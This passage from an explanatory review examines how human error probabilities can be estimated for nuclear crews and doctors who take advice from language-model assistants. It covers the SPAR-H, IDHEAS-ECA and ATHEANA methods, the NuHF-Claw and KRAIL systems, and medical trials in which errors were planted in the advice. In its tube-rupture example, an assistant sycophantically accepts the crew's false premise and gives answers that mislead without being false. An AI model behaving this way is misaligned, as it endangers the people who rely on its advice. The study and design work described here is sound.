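With f set to the Halden rate of 0.5, the HEPs rise from 0.011 to 0.015 and from 0.069 to 0.089. The proportional increase is larger for the sceptical operators because they reject wrong advice more often.

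An analyst also cannot choose w and a separately. Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, cites evidence from aviation, medicine and nuclear work that experts check a highly accurate system less and become less likely to notice when it fails. Suppose a new version of the assistant halves w from 0.1 to 0.05, but operators come to trust it so much that a doubles from 0.3 to 0.6. The product w·a is 0.03 in both cases, so crews follow as many wrong answers as before.

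The formula also shows that an analyst who combines Hildebrandt's proposals can count the same problem twice. This happens if the event tree already has a branch for wrong advice and the analyst also applies a SPAR-H multiplier for an unreliable assistant.

The opposite mistake is possible with IDHEAS-ECA. For some factors, the NRC had studies showing an effect on people but no error rates, so its staff assigned weights of 1.1 or 1.2 until better data became available. The NRC acknowledges that the true effects could be larger or smaller than these weights. An analyst who gave the assistant a weight of 1.2 would raise an HEP of 0.01 to 0.012, which is close to the favourable case in the table and far below the other case.

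### When one failure leads to another

SPAR-H has five levels of dependence, from zero to complete. The analyst chooses a level by considering whether two actions share the same crew, location and cues, and whether they happen close together in time. At the moderate level, a human error probability of P becomes (1 + 6P) ÷ 7, so 0.01 becomes about 0.15. At the high level, it becomes (1 + P) ÷ 2, so 0.01 becomes about 0.5.

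The wiki's entry on *SPAR-H* explains that, with an assistant, the second error depends on whether the first action was right, whether the new advice is right, and how the operator responds to it. The five dependence levels account only for whether the first action was right.

Suppose the crew has wrongly identified generator B as the ruptured one and asks how to lower the reactor's pressure. If the question includes this claim, the assistant may accept it and plan the next step around it. The first error has then made wrong advice more likely. But the assistant might point out that the radiation reading for generator A is rising, which could help the crew correct both errors.

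In a made-up example, the advice after a first error is wrong half the time. The crew then fails 9 times in 10 after wrong advice and 1 time in 10 after right advice, so the HEP for the second action is

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5.

An analyst could get almost the same value by choosing high dependence. If a better assistant were wrong only 1 time in 10, the HEP would fall to 0.18, close to the value for moderate dependence, even though the crew, timing, place and instruments had not changed. The analyst would have no basis on the SPAR-H worksheet for choosing a different level.

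The difficulty is specific to SPAR-H's short list of levels. An event tree can represent the three conditions with eight paths, one for each combination. But analysts would have to estimate a probability for every new branch, and they have no measurements for any of them. Hildebrandt warns that simplifying assumptions may not be conservative.

### Answers that do not fit the branches

All these calculations assume that somebody can sort advice into right and wrong, which is often hard with free text. Suppose again that the tube has broken in generator A. In one conversation, the assistant correctly names A and gives the steps for shutting off its feedwater but not its steam flow. In another, it says A and B are equally likely and recommends comparing their radiation readings. In a third, the operator asks only whether a faulty gauge could explain the falling level in the pressuriser. The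 assistant truthfully replies that it could, and the operator stops thinking about a rupture.

All three answers are right if graders count only false statements as wrong, but all three are wrong if an answer must give the crew what it needed. The crew's response is just as hard to classify, because a crew may follow half of an answer, ask again and get different advice, or take the assistant's failure to mention a rupture as a sign that there isn't one. w and a have no definite values until someone sets the rules for grading.

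A defender of HEPs can reply that nobody needs to grade the assistant's answers if analysts define failure by what happens at the plant, as in the earlier tube-rupture case. Under the NRC's guidance, the definition covers the state the plant should reach, the consequence of failure, the cue that starts the action, and the time available.

By this standard, Hildebrandt's new human failure events have the wrong form. He lists following incorrect advice, overriding correct advice and failing to notice invented information. All three are interactions between the operator and the assistant, and any of them can occur without harm to the plant.

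An accident at the Fort Calhoun plant in Nebraska shows the difference, although the adviser there was human. Dougherty's *Human errors of commission revisited* describes how a safety valve stuck open in July 1992 and coolant leaked from the reactor system. The pressure gauge on the front panel read too high, and two other gauges were out of sight on a back panel. The crew's technical adviser compared the readings and told the senior operator that the front gauge disagreed with the others. The senior operator believed his usual colleague at the panel over the adviser, who came from another team. Relying on the faulty gauge, the crew had turned off two of the three pumps that supplied emergency cooling water. The adviser was right, but the reactor still had enough cooling and the crew's error had negligible consequences.

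Defining failure at the plant also makes it easier to handle answers that are partly right. The analyst can sort conversations into as many categories as necessary, provided that each conversation falls into exactly one. The analyst then multiplies each category's share of conversations by the chance that the crew fails after a conversation in that category, and adds up the results. The figures below are again invented.

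| Assistant's answer | Share of conversations | Chance that the crew fails | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right and complete | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.008 |
| Right, but leaves out a step | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| Several candidates, no choice between them | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.0035 |
| Wrong | 0.03 | 0.60 | 0.018 |
| All answers | 1.00 | | 0.0395 |

The original formula, with 0.03 for wrong advice and 0.01 for failure after any other answer, gives only 0.028. This is too low because the formula counts incomplete and undecided answers as right.

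The total does not depend on how graders categorize the answers, as long as the failure rates come from the same conversations. If they moved the answers with a missing step into the "wrong" category, the chance of failing after a "wrong" answer would fall from 0.60 to about 0.22, and the total would still be 0.0395. Researchers who only wanted the total could count the crews that failed without grading the answers.

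Grading is still useful when the assistant changes, because engineers could put the old questions to the new version, grade its answers and recalculate the total without bringing the crews back. This would work only if crews asked similar questions and reacted to each kind of answer as before. Free text makes both assumptions doubtful, since a different first answer leads to different follow-up questions. The plant outcome gives an HEP a clear meaning for the conversations in a trial, but an analyst still has to argue that later conversations will resemble them.

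### Adding up contexts

ATHEANA offers a way to avoid relying on one average conversation. The analyst identifies the contexts in which a wrong action looks right and calculates

To calculate a human error probability (HEP), analysts multiply three probabilities for each context: that the context occurs, that someone takes the wrong action in it, and that nobody corrects the action in time. They then add the results for all contexts.

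For an assisted crew, averaging probabilities over different situations before multiplying them can change the result a lot. Imagine two equally likely kinds of tube rupture. In the easy kind, the assistant is wrong 1 time in 100, and operators follow 1 in 10 of its wrong answers because the instruments plainly contradict them. In the hard kind, a failed instrument misleads both the assistant and the operators, so the assistant is wrong 19 times in 100 and operators follow 9 in 10 of its wrong answers. The average probability that the assistant is wrong, w, is 0.1, and the average probability that operators follow a wrong answer, a, is 0.5. Multiplying these averages gives 0.05, but calculating each kind separately and then averaging gives 0.086. The first result is too low because the assistant is wrong most often when operators are least able to tell. Analysts should expect this pattern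 because the operators and the assistant draw on the same plant data.

The calculation requires a probability for each context and for the error within it, and analysts can disagree widely about both. In a critique of the 1996 version of ATHEANA, which the NRC revised in 2000, Dougherty showed how large the disagreement can be. The ATHEANA report had analyzed an accident in which a small leak drains coolant while faulty gauges suggest that conditions are normal. The crew turns off the emergency cooling and does not turn it back on. Dougherty kept the report's values for the leak and the gauges but recalculated the probabilities for the crew's actions.

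| Step | ATHEANA example | Dougherty |
|---|---|---|
| Small leak, per year | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Coolant level reads too high | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Pressure gauges stick at a high reading | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Crew turns off cooling and does not restore it | 0.15 | 0.00025 |
| Core damage, per year | 0.000015 | 0.000000025 |

The reason given for the 0.15 in the ATHEANA example was the chance that the accident would happen between two and six in the morning, when people are less alert. Dougherty started from 0.032, another method's value for misinterpreting symptoms that people have noticed, and multiplied it by 6 for the early hours. He then multiplied by 0.5 because the technical adviser might correct the crew, and by 0.14 because experts called in from home might do so. That gave about 0.013. Over the following hours, rising temperatures and other new signs would contradict the crew's view, so he multiplied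 by 0.14 twice more.

Dougherty's main objection was that ATHEANA's developers had stressed context and then left most of it out. They had included the broken gauges but not the procedures, people and later warnings that could help correct the error. He also objected to the term "error-forcing", because a crew that is really forced into an action has no chance of success and so has made no error. The example supports this objection, since crews in its supposedly forcing context would succeed 85 per cent of the time and so were not forced to fail.

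The seven late but successful recoveries at Halden offer some support for Dougherty's emphasis on later warnings. But his figure depends heavily on judgement, because he set three of his multipliers to 0.14, the usual value for moderate dependence, instead of deriving them from observed crews. The two estimates for the same accident differ by a factor of 600, with no language model involved.

Bernhard Reer reviewed the whole group of methods in *Review of advances in human reliability analysis of errors of commission* (2008). He considered modelling several contexts for one error an important advance, but found that analysts still had difficulty doing this and assigning a probability to the error in each context.

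Another reduction in Dougherty's calculation, multiplying by 0.14 for one more adviser, would be hard to defend if the assistant reads the same stuck gauges as the crew, because it would offer little independent evidence. Under the NRC's guidance for IDHEAS-ECA, analysts may credit recovery only if the crew can still go back and do the task correctly, has a cue that something is wrong, has someone responsible for noticing it, and has enough time. They should give less credit if the recovery relies on the same context as the original error. An assistant with access to the back-panel gauges might deserve some credit.

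### Do the methods need new parts?

Hildebrandt's colleague Andreas Bye is less convinced that assistants require new methods. He accepts that digital controls and automation can introduce new failure modes, but suspects that AI may add none beyond those of automation, so he expects HRA methods that start from the human's role to remain usable. The NRC similarly describes IDHEAS-ECA as "technology neutral", and an analyst could record misleading advice under the method's existing factor for the reliability of information.

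Bye has a good case for most of Hildebrandt's list. Operators ignored nuisance alarms, trusted faulty automation and misread its mode long before language models existed. Sycophancy is harder to fit in because an assistant's answer, unlike a pressure gauge's reading, can change with how the operator words the question. A junior colleague might also agree too readily with a senior one, so the problem has a precedent within crews, but not in the equipment that analysts usually rate under ergonomics. The three methods have places for most of these failures but mainly lack evidence about how often they happen.

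Bye's support for probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) rests on a similar view, that new technology does not change how safe a plant has to be. He contrasts 94 per cent accuracy with a failure rate of one in a million. In the four-branch formula, 94 per cent accuracy makes w 0.06. If operators followed every wrong answer and o were 0.01, the HEP would be about 0.07. With a perfect assistant it would still be 0.01, ten thousand times the rate Bye mentions, so better advice alone could not bring the failure rate of a crew's action near one in a million. Plants reach such low figures by combining the crew with equipment that works independently of it, as in the earlier event tree. Bye discusses such designs, in which the safety claim rests on conventional systems in parallel with the AI.

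Bye also worries that operators who only monitor and review will lose the skill to intervene. In the extended formula, that would raise f, the chance of failing after rejecting wrong advice, and probably a as well. One response he suggests, which he calls a "wild idea", is to give operators good and bad advice in random order so that they have to stay alert. If the deliberate errors raised w from 0.05 to 0.2, crews would follow fewer wrong answers than before only if a fell to less than a quarter of its former value.

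Researchers could try the same idea in a simulator without that risk. They could plant wrong answers, count how many crews followed them, and see how many of the others still finished in time. Those counts would supply some of the missing data by giving estimates of a and f for nuclear crews. Medical researchers have already measured how often people follow wrong advice from a language model, but their participants were not control-room crews.

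## A control-room system that limits AI advice by a computed error probability

Hildebrandt calculates HEPs in advance, for use in a risk assessment. In *NuHF-Claw*, Xiao, Tong and colleagues (2026) at Tsinghua University propose recalculating the HEP while operators are working and using it to limit what an AI system may do. Their design is for control rooms where operators use screens instead of panels of switches. When the HEP for a step is high, the software may only suggest an action, and the operator must approve it. An HEP used this way may not need to be as accurate as one in an event tree.

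### From plant data to a limit

NuHF-Claw starts with data from the plant or, for now, from a simulator. A neural network takes in 33 measurements, such as reactor power and helium temperature, and classifies the fault. The rest of the calculation depends on that diagnosis, so if the network misclassified a tube rupture, the software would assess the wrong procedure.

The software then turns the written procedure into a map of the screens and buttons the operator will need. For example, reducing the feedwater flow becomes three clicks at fixed positions and one typed number. The map is also meant to stop the AI system from inventing steps.

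Next, a simulated operator works through the clicks. The simulation uses ACT-R, a computer model of how people see, remember and act. A language model writes the code for each task, and the simulation estimates how long the steps will take and how heavy the workload will be. Xiao and colleagues also promise an estimate of situation awareness, meaning how well the operator understands the state of the plant, but they give no method for measuring it.

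The HEP has two parts. The simulated times give Pt, the chance that the operator runs out of time. KRAIL, a separate system based on a language model, supplies Pc, the chance that the operator fails for any other reason. In the IDHEAS framework, as Xing and colleagues explain, the two combine as

HEP = 1 − (1 − Pc) × (1 − Pt).

If Pc is 0.04 and Pt is 0.10, the HEP is about 0.14. NuHF-Claw instead feeds both values, along with workload and signs of confusion, into a Bayesian network, a model of how probabilities depend on one another. The network produces a single "Action Risk Probability", which the software compares with a preset limit. Xiao and colleagues do not publish the limit or the network's probabilities.

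When the computed error probability is below the limit, the software may give minor help with moving between screens. Above the limit, it shows its suggestion with an explanation of the risk and waits for the operator's approval. The limit therefore restricts only what the software may do alone, so a wrong suggestion can still reach the operator, and would do so when the operator is overloaded or short of time. Approval then protects the plant only if the operator is unlikely to follow wrong advice, and a heavy workload probably makes the operator more likely to follow it.

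The calculation also leaves out the chance that the suggestion is wrong. Pc and Pt describe the operator's task, so an easy task with plenty of time gets a low HEP even if the software has picked the wrong step. To prevent this, NuHF-Claw relies on its map, which confines suggestions to existing procedures. The design also has no stage where an operator types an open question. These limits make the HEP easier to define, but they also remove most of the free text that made the number doubtful.

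### Where KRAIL finds its numbers

*KRAIL* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to find base human error probabilities in the NRC's IDHEAS-DATA tables. A user describes a task, and the model (Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet) proposes the type of failure and the conditions that apply. An expert accepts or corrects the proposal, and the software looks up the matching error rate, so the language model does not generate the number.

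The group tested KRAIL on 96 cases taken from studies behind the tables. After the model had seen five worked examples, its top five answers included the right performance shaping factor in 78 per cent of cases about familiarity with the scenario, 89 per cent of those about the quality of information, and 72 per cent of those about complexity. Accepting any of the top five answers is fair for a tool that offers choices to an expert, but the description of NuHF-Claw mentions no expert who would choose during operation. The test also checked only whether KRAIL classified cases as the tables do, not whether its HEPs matched how often people fail.

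A wrong classification can change the result enormously, as some of the entries show.

| Task | Error rate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Crew dismisses critical data, with no prior bias | 0.0016 | Expert judgement |
| Crew dismisses critical data after forming a bias | 0.25 | Expert judgement |
| Operators misdiagnose an unusual event in simulator training | 0.12 | 8 failures in 69 |
| Halden crews fail to start bleed and feed on time, with two false level readings | 0.7 | 7 failures in 10 |

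The first two entries differ only in whether the crew has already formed a mistaken view of the accident, which no sensor measures directly, yet one rate is more than 150 times the other. Both rates are experts' estimates. Xing and colleagues say such estimates are "not true human error data" but accept them as evidence if the experts followed a formal procedure.

Xing and colleagues warn that even the observed rates in the tables include the effects of other conditions, which analysts must remove before inferring an HEP. The Halden crews, for instance, were also trying to lower the pressure in the steam generators. If KRAIL returned 0.7 as the base value and the software then raised it because the crew was multitasking, the software would count the same difficulty twice.

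Removing those effects takes judgement too. In simulator training, operators missed 4 of 1,872 alarms, a rate of about 0.002. NRC staff divided this rate by 5 to 10 to allow for other possible difficulties. They adjusted other evidence similarly and, using twelve sources in all, chose 0.0001 as the lowest HEP for detecting information.

None of these base values comes from people receiving advice from a language model. Xing and colleagues drafted their report in 2021, before such assistants were in common use. The closest evidence is an experiment with pilots in simulated icy conditions, which Xing and Chang (2018) summarise in *Use of IDHEAS to Generalize Human Performance Data*. Pilots stalled in 18 per cent of cases with an accurate display of the ice and in 30 per cent without the display. When 30 per cent of the display's information was inaccurate, they stalled in 89 per cent of cases.

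This is good evidence that a faulty aid can be worse than no aid. But the display did not answer questions or defend its readings, so the results cannot give a base value for conversations with an assistant.

### Two experts review a machine's analysis

Finding a base value is only one part of an IDHEAS-ECA analysis. Hildebrandt and Arigi (2025), in *From Checklists to Chatbots*, asked a later Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.1, to write a simple and a complex tube-rupture scenario and then analyse both with the method. They gave it no plant documents. Jing Xing and James Chang, two of the NRC researchers who developed the method, reviewed the work.

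The scenarios were technically coherent, but the analysis did not follow IDHEAS-ECA. It left out the accident narrative, the timeline and the task analysis. It also treated cooling the reactor and lowering its pressure as two human failure events, though analysts commonly model them as one because each affects the other. Adding their HEPs could count one failure twice.

Other mistakes would tend to make the crew look too reliable. The model credited warning signs that appeared before the reactor shut down, whereas a PRA typically credits only the cues named in the procedure. It also rated some conditions as helpful, but a performance shaping factor in IDHEAS-ECA can only raise the HEP or leave it unchanged.

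The model also used the outdated term "teamwork" for coordination between teams. More seriously, it named the "dominant failure modes" before anyone had calculated an HEP.

Because the model produced no HEPs, the review cannot show how much a model's HEPs would differ from an expert's. The review also covered only one model, and newer ones may follow the method better.

KRAIL avoids some of these mistakes by giving the model the NRC's tables and a fixed set of categories. Hildebrandt (2026), in *Knowledge Requirements, Agentic Architectures, and Prompt Evolution for LLM-Supported Human Reliability Analysis*, argues that this is not enough, because a model can find the right passage and still apply it at the wrong stage. He recommends that the software stop when evidence is missing and treat the inputs to every HEP as a draft until a human reviewer accepts them.

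Such a review is hard to fit in when the HEP is recalculated during an accident, since KRAIL alone can take up to 150 seconds. If a crew with ten minutes for a seven-minute task waited that long before starting, its chance of running out of time would rise from about 0.10 to 0.40. A plant could have experts approve a Pc for each procedure step beforehand and let the software update only Pt. But the HEP would then no longer reflect unexpected conditions such as a misleading gauge, which caused much trouble at Halden.

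### What the simulator trial measured

Xiao and colleagues tested parts of NuHF-Claw on a full-scope simulator of the HTR-PM600, a gas-cooled reactor. They recruited three graduate students in nuclear science and trained them to use the simulator. Each student spent 20 to 40 minutes on a shutdown procedure that included adjusting temperatures and checking valves. The researchers offered a reward for speed to create stress. They also had the students mark each action on a card before and after doing it, which they say effectively eliminated omitted steps.

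The number of participants is unclear, because a later passage refers to six. The paper reports about three hours of data, but three students working for at most 40 minutes each could have produced no more than two hours.

The researchers recorded the screens, cursor movements and video, and gave the participants a standard workload questionnaire afterwards. The simulated operator's workload scores were 55.8, 33.3 and 36.7 out of 100 for three control-room roles. Xiao and colleagues report that the model explained more than 90 per cent of the variation, but do not give the questionnaire scores or say how many measurements they used. They also say the predicted times closely matched the cursor data, but give no figures for this.

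The results include no HEPs, no measure of situation awareness, no figure for how often the software restricted its own actions and no comparison with people working without the system. Xiao and colleagues conclude that NuHF-Claw can constrain unsafe recommendations, but they report no case in which it did so. They leave trials with working crews to future research.

Students may also be a poor guide to how operators would respond. In *Simulator Data Analysis to Inform Digitalized Environment Impacts on Human Reliability*, Park, Boring and Ulrich (2024) compared students with licensed operators on a simplified reactor simulator. Students' error probability was about four times as high on tasks with automatic control as on manual tasks, apparently because many stopped watching the core temperature. Operators' error probability was 1.7 times as high, a difference that was not statistically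 significant.

### Forecast, index or trigger

A human error probability (HEP) can be used to forecast failures, rank situations, or trigger an intervention. NuHF-Claw uses it as a trigger, but calling it a probability suggests that it is also a forecast.

If the HEP is used as a forecast, crews should fail in about 4 per cent of cases over many situations with an assigned HEP of 0.04. Checking this requires counts of failures and opportunities for failure among crews using the same kind of assistant. During the test, the software would also have to calculate the HEP without acting on it, because a successful intervention would prevent the predicted failures and make a good forecast look too pessimistic.

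An index only has to rank situations correctly, so multiplying every HEP by ten would leave it intact, though it would ruin a forecast. To check the ranking, researchers would need to test crews in situations of varying difficulty and see whether they fail more often where the HEP is higher. NuHF-Claw's workload scores come closest to this, but they rank three roles by effort, not situations by failure rate.

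Using a trigger requires evidence that intervening does more good than harm. Suppose that an assistant makes 1,000 suggestions and that, without extra checks, crews would fail after 40 of them. The software triggers an extra check on 200 suggestions, including 30 of those 40, and a check prevents half of the failures it covers. Because checks take time, assume that they also cause a failure in 1 per cent of the checked cases that would otherwise have gone well. The table compares this with checking every suggestion and with checking 200 at random.

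| | Software picks 200 | Check all 1,000 | Pick 200 at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures prevented | 15 | 20 | 4 |
| Failures caused | 1.7 | 9.6 | 1.9 |
| Net reduction | 13.3 | 10.4 | 2.1 |

A poorly calibrated HEP can therefore still be a useful trigger. If every HEP were ten times too high, engineers could raise the limit by the same factor and the software would pick the same 200 suggestions. But the HEPs have to rank the suggestions reasonably well, or the software will do little better than chance. It also matters how often checks cause failures. If they did so in only 0.1 per cent of the other cases, checking everything would be better, and the plant would not need an HEP.

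Calibration matters again if the limit comes from a risk assessment. Suppose a plant can tolerate an HEP of up to 0.05 and sets the limit there. If the calculated values are ten times too low, the software will not intervene until the true probability reaches 0.5. Even a limit that engineers tuned in a simulator may stop working when the supplier replaces the language model, because the new model may classify the same situations differently.

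For an event tree, the plant would still need to know how often crews fail with the trigger operating. Researchers could measure this by comparing crews who use NuHF-Claw with crews who check every suggestion and crews with no assistant. The comparison would need to include wrong suggestions at busy moments, when NuHF-Claw relies most on the operator's approval.

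## Medical trials of people consulting language models

Medical researchers have run a kind of controlled trial that nuclear researchers still lack. In these trials, people consult a language model about a fault they cannot see directly, and other experts score their decisions. In one trial, researchers planted errors in the advice and measured how much worse doctors did. In another, members of the public typed their own questions to a chatbot, and the transcripts show where the conversations went wrong.

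### Errors planted in doctors' advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to question them and how to judge their output. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six patients from short written case descriptions (vignettes). They could read or ignore recommendations from OpenAI's GPT-4o model.

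The researchers randomly chose 22 doctors to receive the model's recommendations unaltered. The other 22 received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Three doctors who did not know which group an answer came from scored each participant's reasoning and top-ranked diagnosis.

| | Sound advice in all six cases | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95 per cent interval) |
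|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| First-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

The adjusted differences come from a statistical model, so they are not the same as the simple gaps of 11.6 and 14.4 points.

An HEP needs a failure rate, and these are scores. According to the trial's registration, as copied by MedPath, a first-choice diagnosis earned 18 points if it was the most accurate one, 9 if it was a reasonable alternative and 0 if it was wrong. Subtracting the mean percentage score from 100 therefore approximates the failure rate only if few diagnoses earned half marks. Scores between 0 and 100 with a mean of 76.1 can have a standard deviation of at most about 43, which occurs when every score is either 0 or 100. The reported standard deviation is 42.5, so nearly every diagnosis must have been fully right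 or fully wrong. The failure rates were therefore close to 9.5 per cent with sound advice and 23.9 per cent with mixed advice.

The second rate is an average over three cases with sound advice and three with flawed advice. If the doctors failed as often in the sound cases as the other group did, their failure rate in the flawed cases was

2 × 0.239 − 0.095 = 0.38.

With the adjusted difference, the result is 0.46, with an interval of about 0.30 to 0.63. Wrong advice therefore made these doctors roughly four times as likely to get the diagnosis wrong.

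The 0.38 includes doctors who did not consult the model, so it is not quite the chance that a doctor follows wrong advice after reading it. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70 per cent of the participants consulted the model. If wrong advice had no effect on the rest, those who consulted it failed in about half of the flawed cases. An analyst has to choose between 0.38, which applies to doctors who have an assistant available, and the higher value, which applies to doctors who consult it.

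The trial cannot provide an HEP for doctors in ordinary practice, because the researchers chose how often the advice was wrong. They made it wrong in half the cases, and the doctors failed 24 per cent of the time. If the advice had been wrong in one case in ten and nothing else had changed, the doctors would have failed about 12 per cent of the time, and at one in a hundred, just under 10 per cent. The trial also had no group without advice, so it does not show whether doctors would be better off without an assistant.

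Doctors might also follow errors more readily if errors were rare, because those in the trial met one in half their cases and had good reason to become suspicious. The researchers made the errors clinically significant, and a model's natural mistakes may be easier to spot, or may cluster in cases that doctors also find hard. Recruiting more doctors would narrow the interval but solve none of these problems, since there would still be only three flawed cases.

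### How much the rate varies

The effect of wrong advice varies widely across studies of other decision aids. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* reports a similar comparison for clinicians using a system that suggests whether a child has autism. The table gives the share of wrong answers in each study.

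| People | After right advice | After wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| AI-trained doctors (derived from the trial above) | 9.5% | about 38% |
| Clinicians diagnosing autism | 37.5% | 60.0% |
| Very experienced radiologists | 17.7% | 54.5% |
| Moderately experienced radiologists | 18.7% | 75.2% |
| Inexperienced radiologists | 20.3% | 80.2% |

The radiologists had similar failure rates after correct advice, whatever their experience, but the inexperienced ones did much worse than the experts after wrong advice. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* also reports that, in a small simulation with 20 trainee radiologists, the more advanced trainees had less than a tenth of the odds of an error from automation bias that the less advanced trainees had (odds ratio 0.09).

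Some studies in the same literature report much lower rates because they count different things. Stein cites studies in which, in 6 to 11 per cent of cases, clinicians changed a correct answer to a wrong one after consulting a computer aid. That measure leaves out anyone who had no answer before reading the advice. An operator facing a puzzling set of alarms may well have no prior answer, so an analyst who used 0.06 as the probability of following wrong advice would be too optimistic.

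Stein also cites an experiment that did include unaided clinicians. Accurate advice raised their accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, and systematically biased advice lowered it by 11.3 points. If both effects stayed constant, the aid would improve accuracy overall as long as it was wrong in fewer than about 20 to 28 per cent of cases. Qazi and colleagues could not calculate such a limit because their trial had no unaided group against which to measure the benefit of accurate advice.

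The design of the aid also matters. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a second trial, which gave 72 doctors with AI training six vignettes with recommendations from a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1. For both groups, the recommendations contained deliberate errors in three cases. One group also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test, and a traffic light for each case showing how three other language models rated the recommendation. That group's reasoning scores were 7.6 points higher (interval 1.4 to 13.9).

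The improvement means that the chance of following wrong advice depends on both the doctor and the display. A plant that added or removed such a warning would need a new estimate, even if the operators and the model stayed the same. The trial provides little evidence about whether ChatGPT-5.1 is safer than GPT-4o, because the researchers planted the errors and every doctor received some of them.

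*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real care, found no sign of doctors copying a model's output. A chatbot interviewed patients before they saw a specialist. A classifier then did hardly better than chance at telling the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who had not. This is reassuring about routine use, but the test was for a general change in the notes. If the chatbot were wrong about one patient in a hundred and the doctor believed it each time, the notes as a whole would look much the same.

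### Models that did well alone and poorly with users

In the trials by Qazi and colleagues, the researchers supplied the recommendations, so a badly worded question could not make the advice worse. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, studied people's conversations with the models. They recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each person one or two of ten medical scenarios, such as a student who suddenly develops a severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to imagine that they were the patient. They chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice.

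Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the right course of action. Four others, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that a patient might reasonably consider. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group whose members could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service site. Each of the four groups gave 600 responses.

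When the researchers gave the models the full text of the scenarios, the models identified at least one relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases on average. People using the models did so in fewer than 34.5 per cent. The models alone were right about the course of action 56.3 per cent of the time, while people using them were right less than 44.2 per cent of the time.

The control group chose the right course of action about as often as the people with a model, and was clearly better at naming relevant conditions. Its odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high (interval 1.45 to 2.13). If a third of the people with a model named one, for example, about 47 per cent of the control group would have done so. The abstract says only that people with a model were "no better than the control group", which is true of both measures but omits that they did worse at naming conditions.

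This control group is the right comparison for a risk assessment, because an assistant in a control room would also replace or supplement something people already use. The same chatbots might have looked useful if the control group had received no help.

### What got lost in each direction

Bean and colleagues searched every conversation for relevant conditions, which lets a reader follow the information from the model to the user's final answer.

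| | Model given the full case | Model in conversation | Relevant conditions in the user's final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 0.42 to 0.54 |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 0.39 to 0.50 |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 0.34 to 0.43 |
| Control group | | | 0.55 to 0.67 |

The first two columns show how often the model named at least one relevant condition. The last column shows the 95 per cent interval for the average number of conditions that people listed.

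The drop from the first column to the second arose mostly from how users described their scenarios to the model. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important symptoms. In seven of those 16, the user mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. One user whose scenario involved gallstones did not tell the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Others asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which gave the model little opportunity to suggest anything else.

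The models also misinterpreted users' messages. In two conversations, a model wrote mainly about one minor detail, such as a mention of Saudi Arabia. In two others, it first made a correct suggestion, then added wrong ones when the user supplied more detail.

Two users described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, to GPT-4o in very similar words. It advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Only the second user had said that the headache came on suddenly, which is one of the main warning signs of such a bleed. The model should have asked the first user about this. Bean and colleagues treat the example as an extreme case of inconsistency, but missing information explains it at least as well. The first user resembles the operator who forgets to mention the radiation monitor.

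Information also got lost on the way from the model to the user. A relevant condition came up in at least about two thirds of conversations, but it reached the final answer in barely a third of cases. Even if every correct answer came from the model, users can have passed on its correct suggestion only about half the time. On average, a model mentioned 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0 per cent were relevant. Users listed 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7 per cent were relevant, only slightly better than if they had picked from the model's suggestions at random.

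Some users judged the advice by its tone, and one explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another user withheld symptoms to see whether the model would still reach the right answer. Some users also recovered from errors. One with no medical training steered the conversation back after Llama 3 misinterpreted the symptoms, and reached the correct conclusion.

Of the models tested, Command R+ did worst when given the full case and best in conversation, but its users then listed the fewest relevant conditions. The differences between the models in conversation are within the margin of error, so its move from worst to best may be partly chance. Even so, a buyer who chose the model with the best score on the full cases would have had no reason to expect its users to get the best results.

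### Why simulated patients were a poor substitute

Trials with people are slow, so developers often test a chatbot with a second language model that plays the user. Bean and colleagues repeated their experiment this way. They gave GPT-4o each scenario, told it to act as a patient without medical knowledge, and had it consult each of the three models ten times per scenario.

The simulated patients did better than the real participants on both measures, naming a relevant condition in 60.7 per cent of cases and choosing the right course of action in 57.3 per cent. They were also far too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or all ten chose a wrong one.

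The simulated users were also of little use for ranking scenarios by how hard people found them. If simulated and real users agreed, each extra point of simulated accuracy would go with about one extra point of human accuracy. For the course of action, the actual increase was between 0.20 and 0.33 points, depending on the model. For the conditions, it was zero or slightly negative.

Later work on simulated users suggests a reason. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026), real users needed 34 words for each part of their task, 40 per cent fewer than any of the simulators tested. Ordinary chatbots told to play a user also tended to give too much information at the start and then repeat it. In *Inspectable LLM-Simulated Participants for Qualitative Interview Rehearsal* (2026), researchers who practised interviews on simulated people found them unusually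 articulate and cooperative, and their answers unusually complete.
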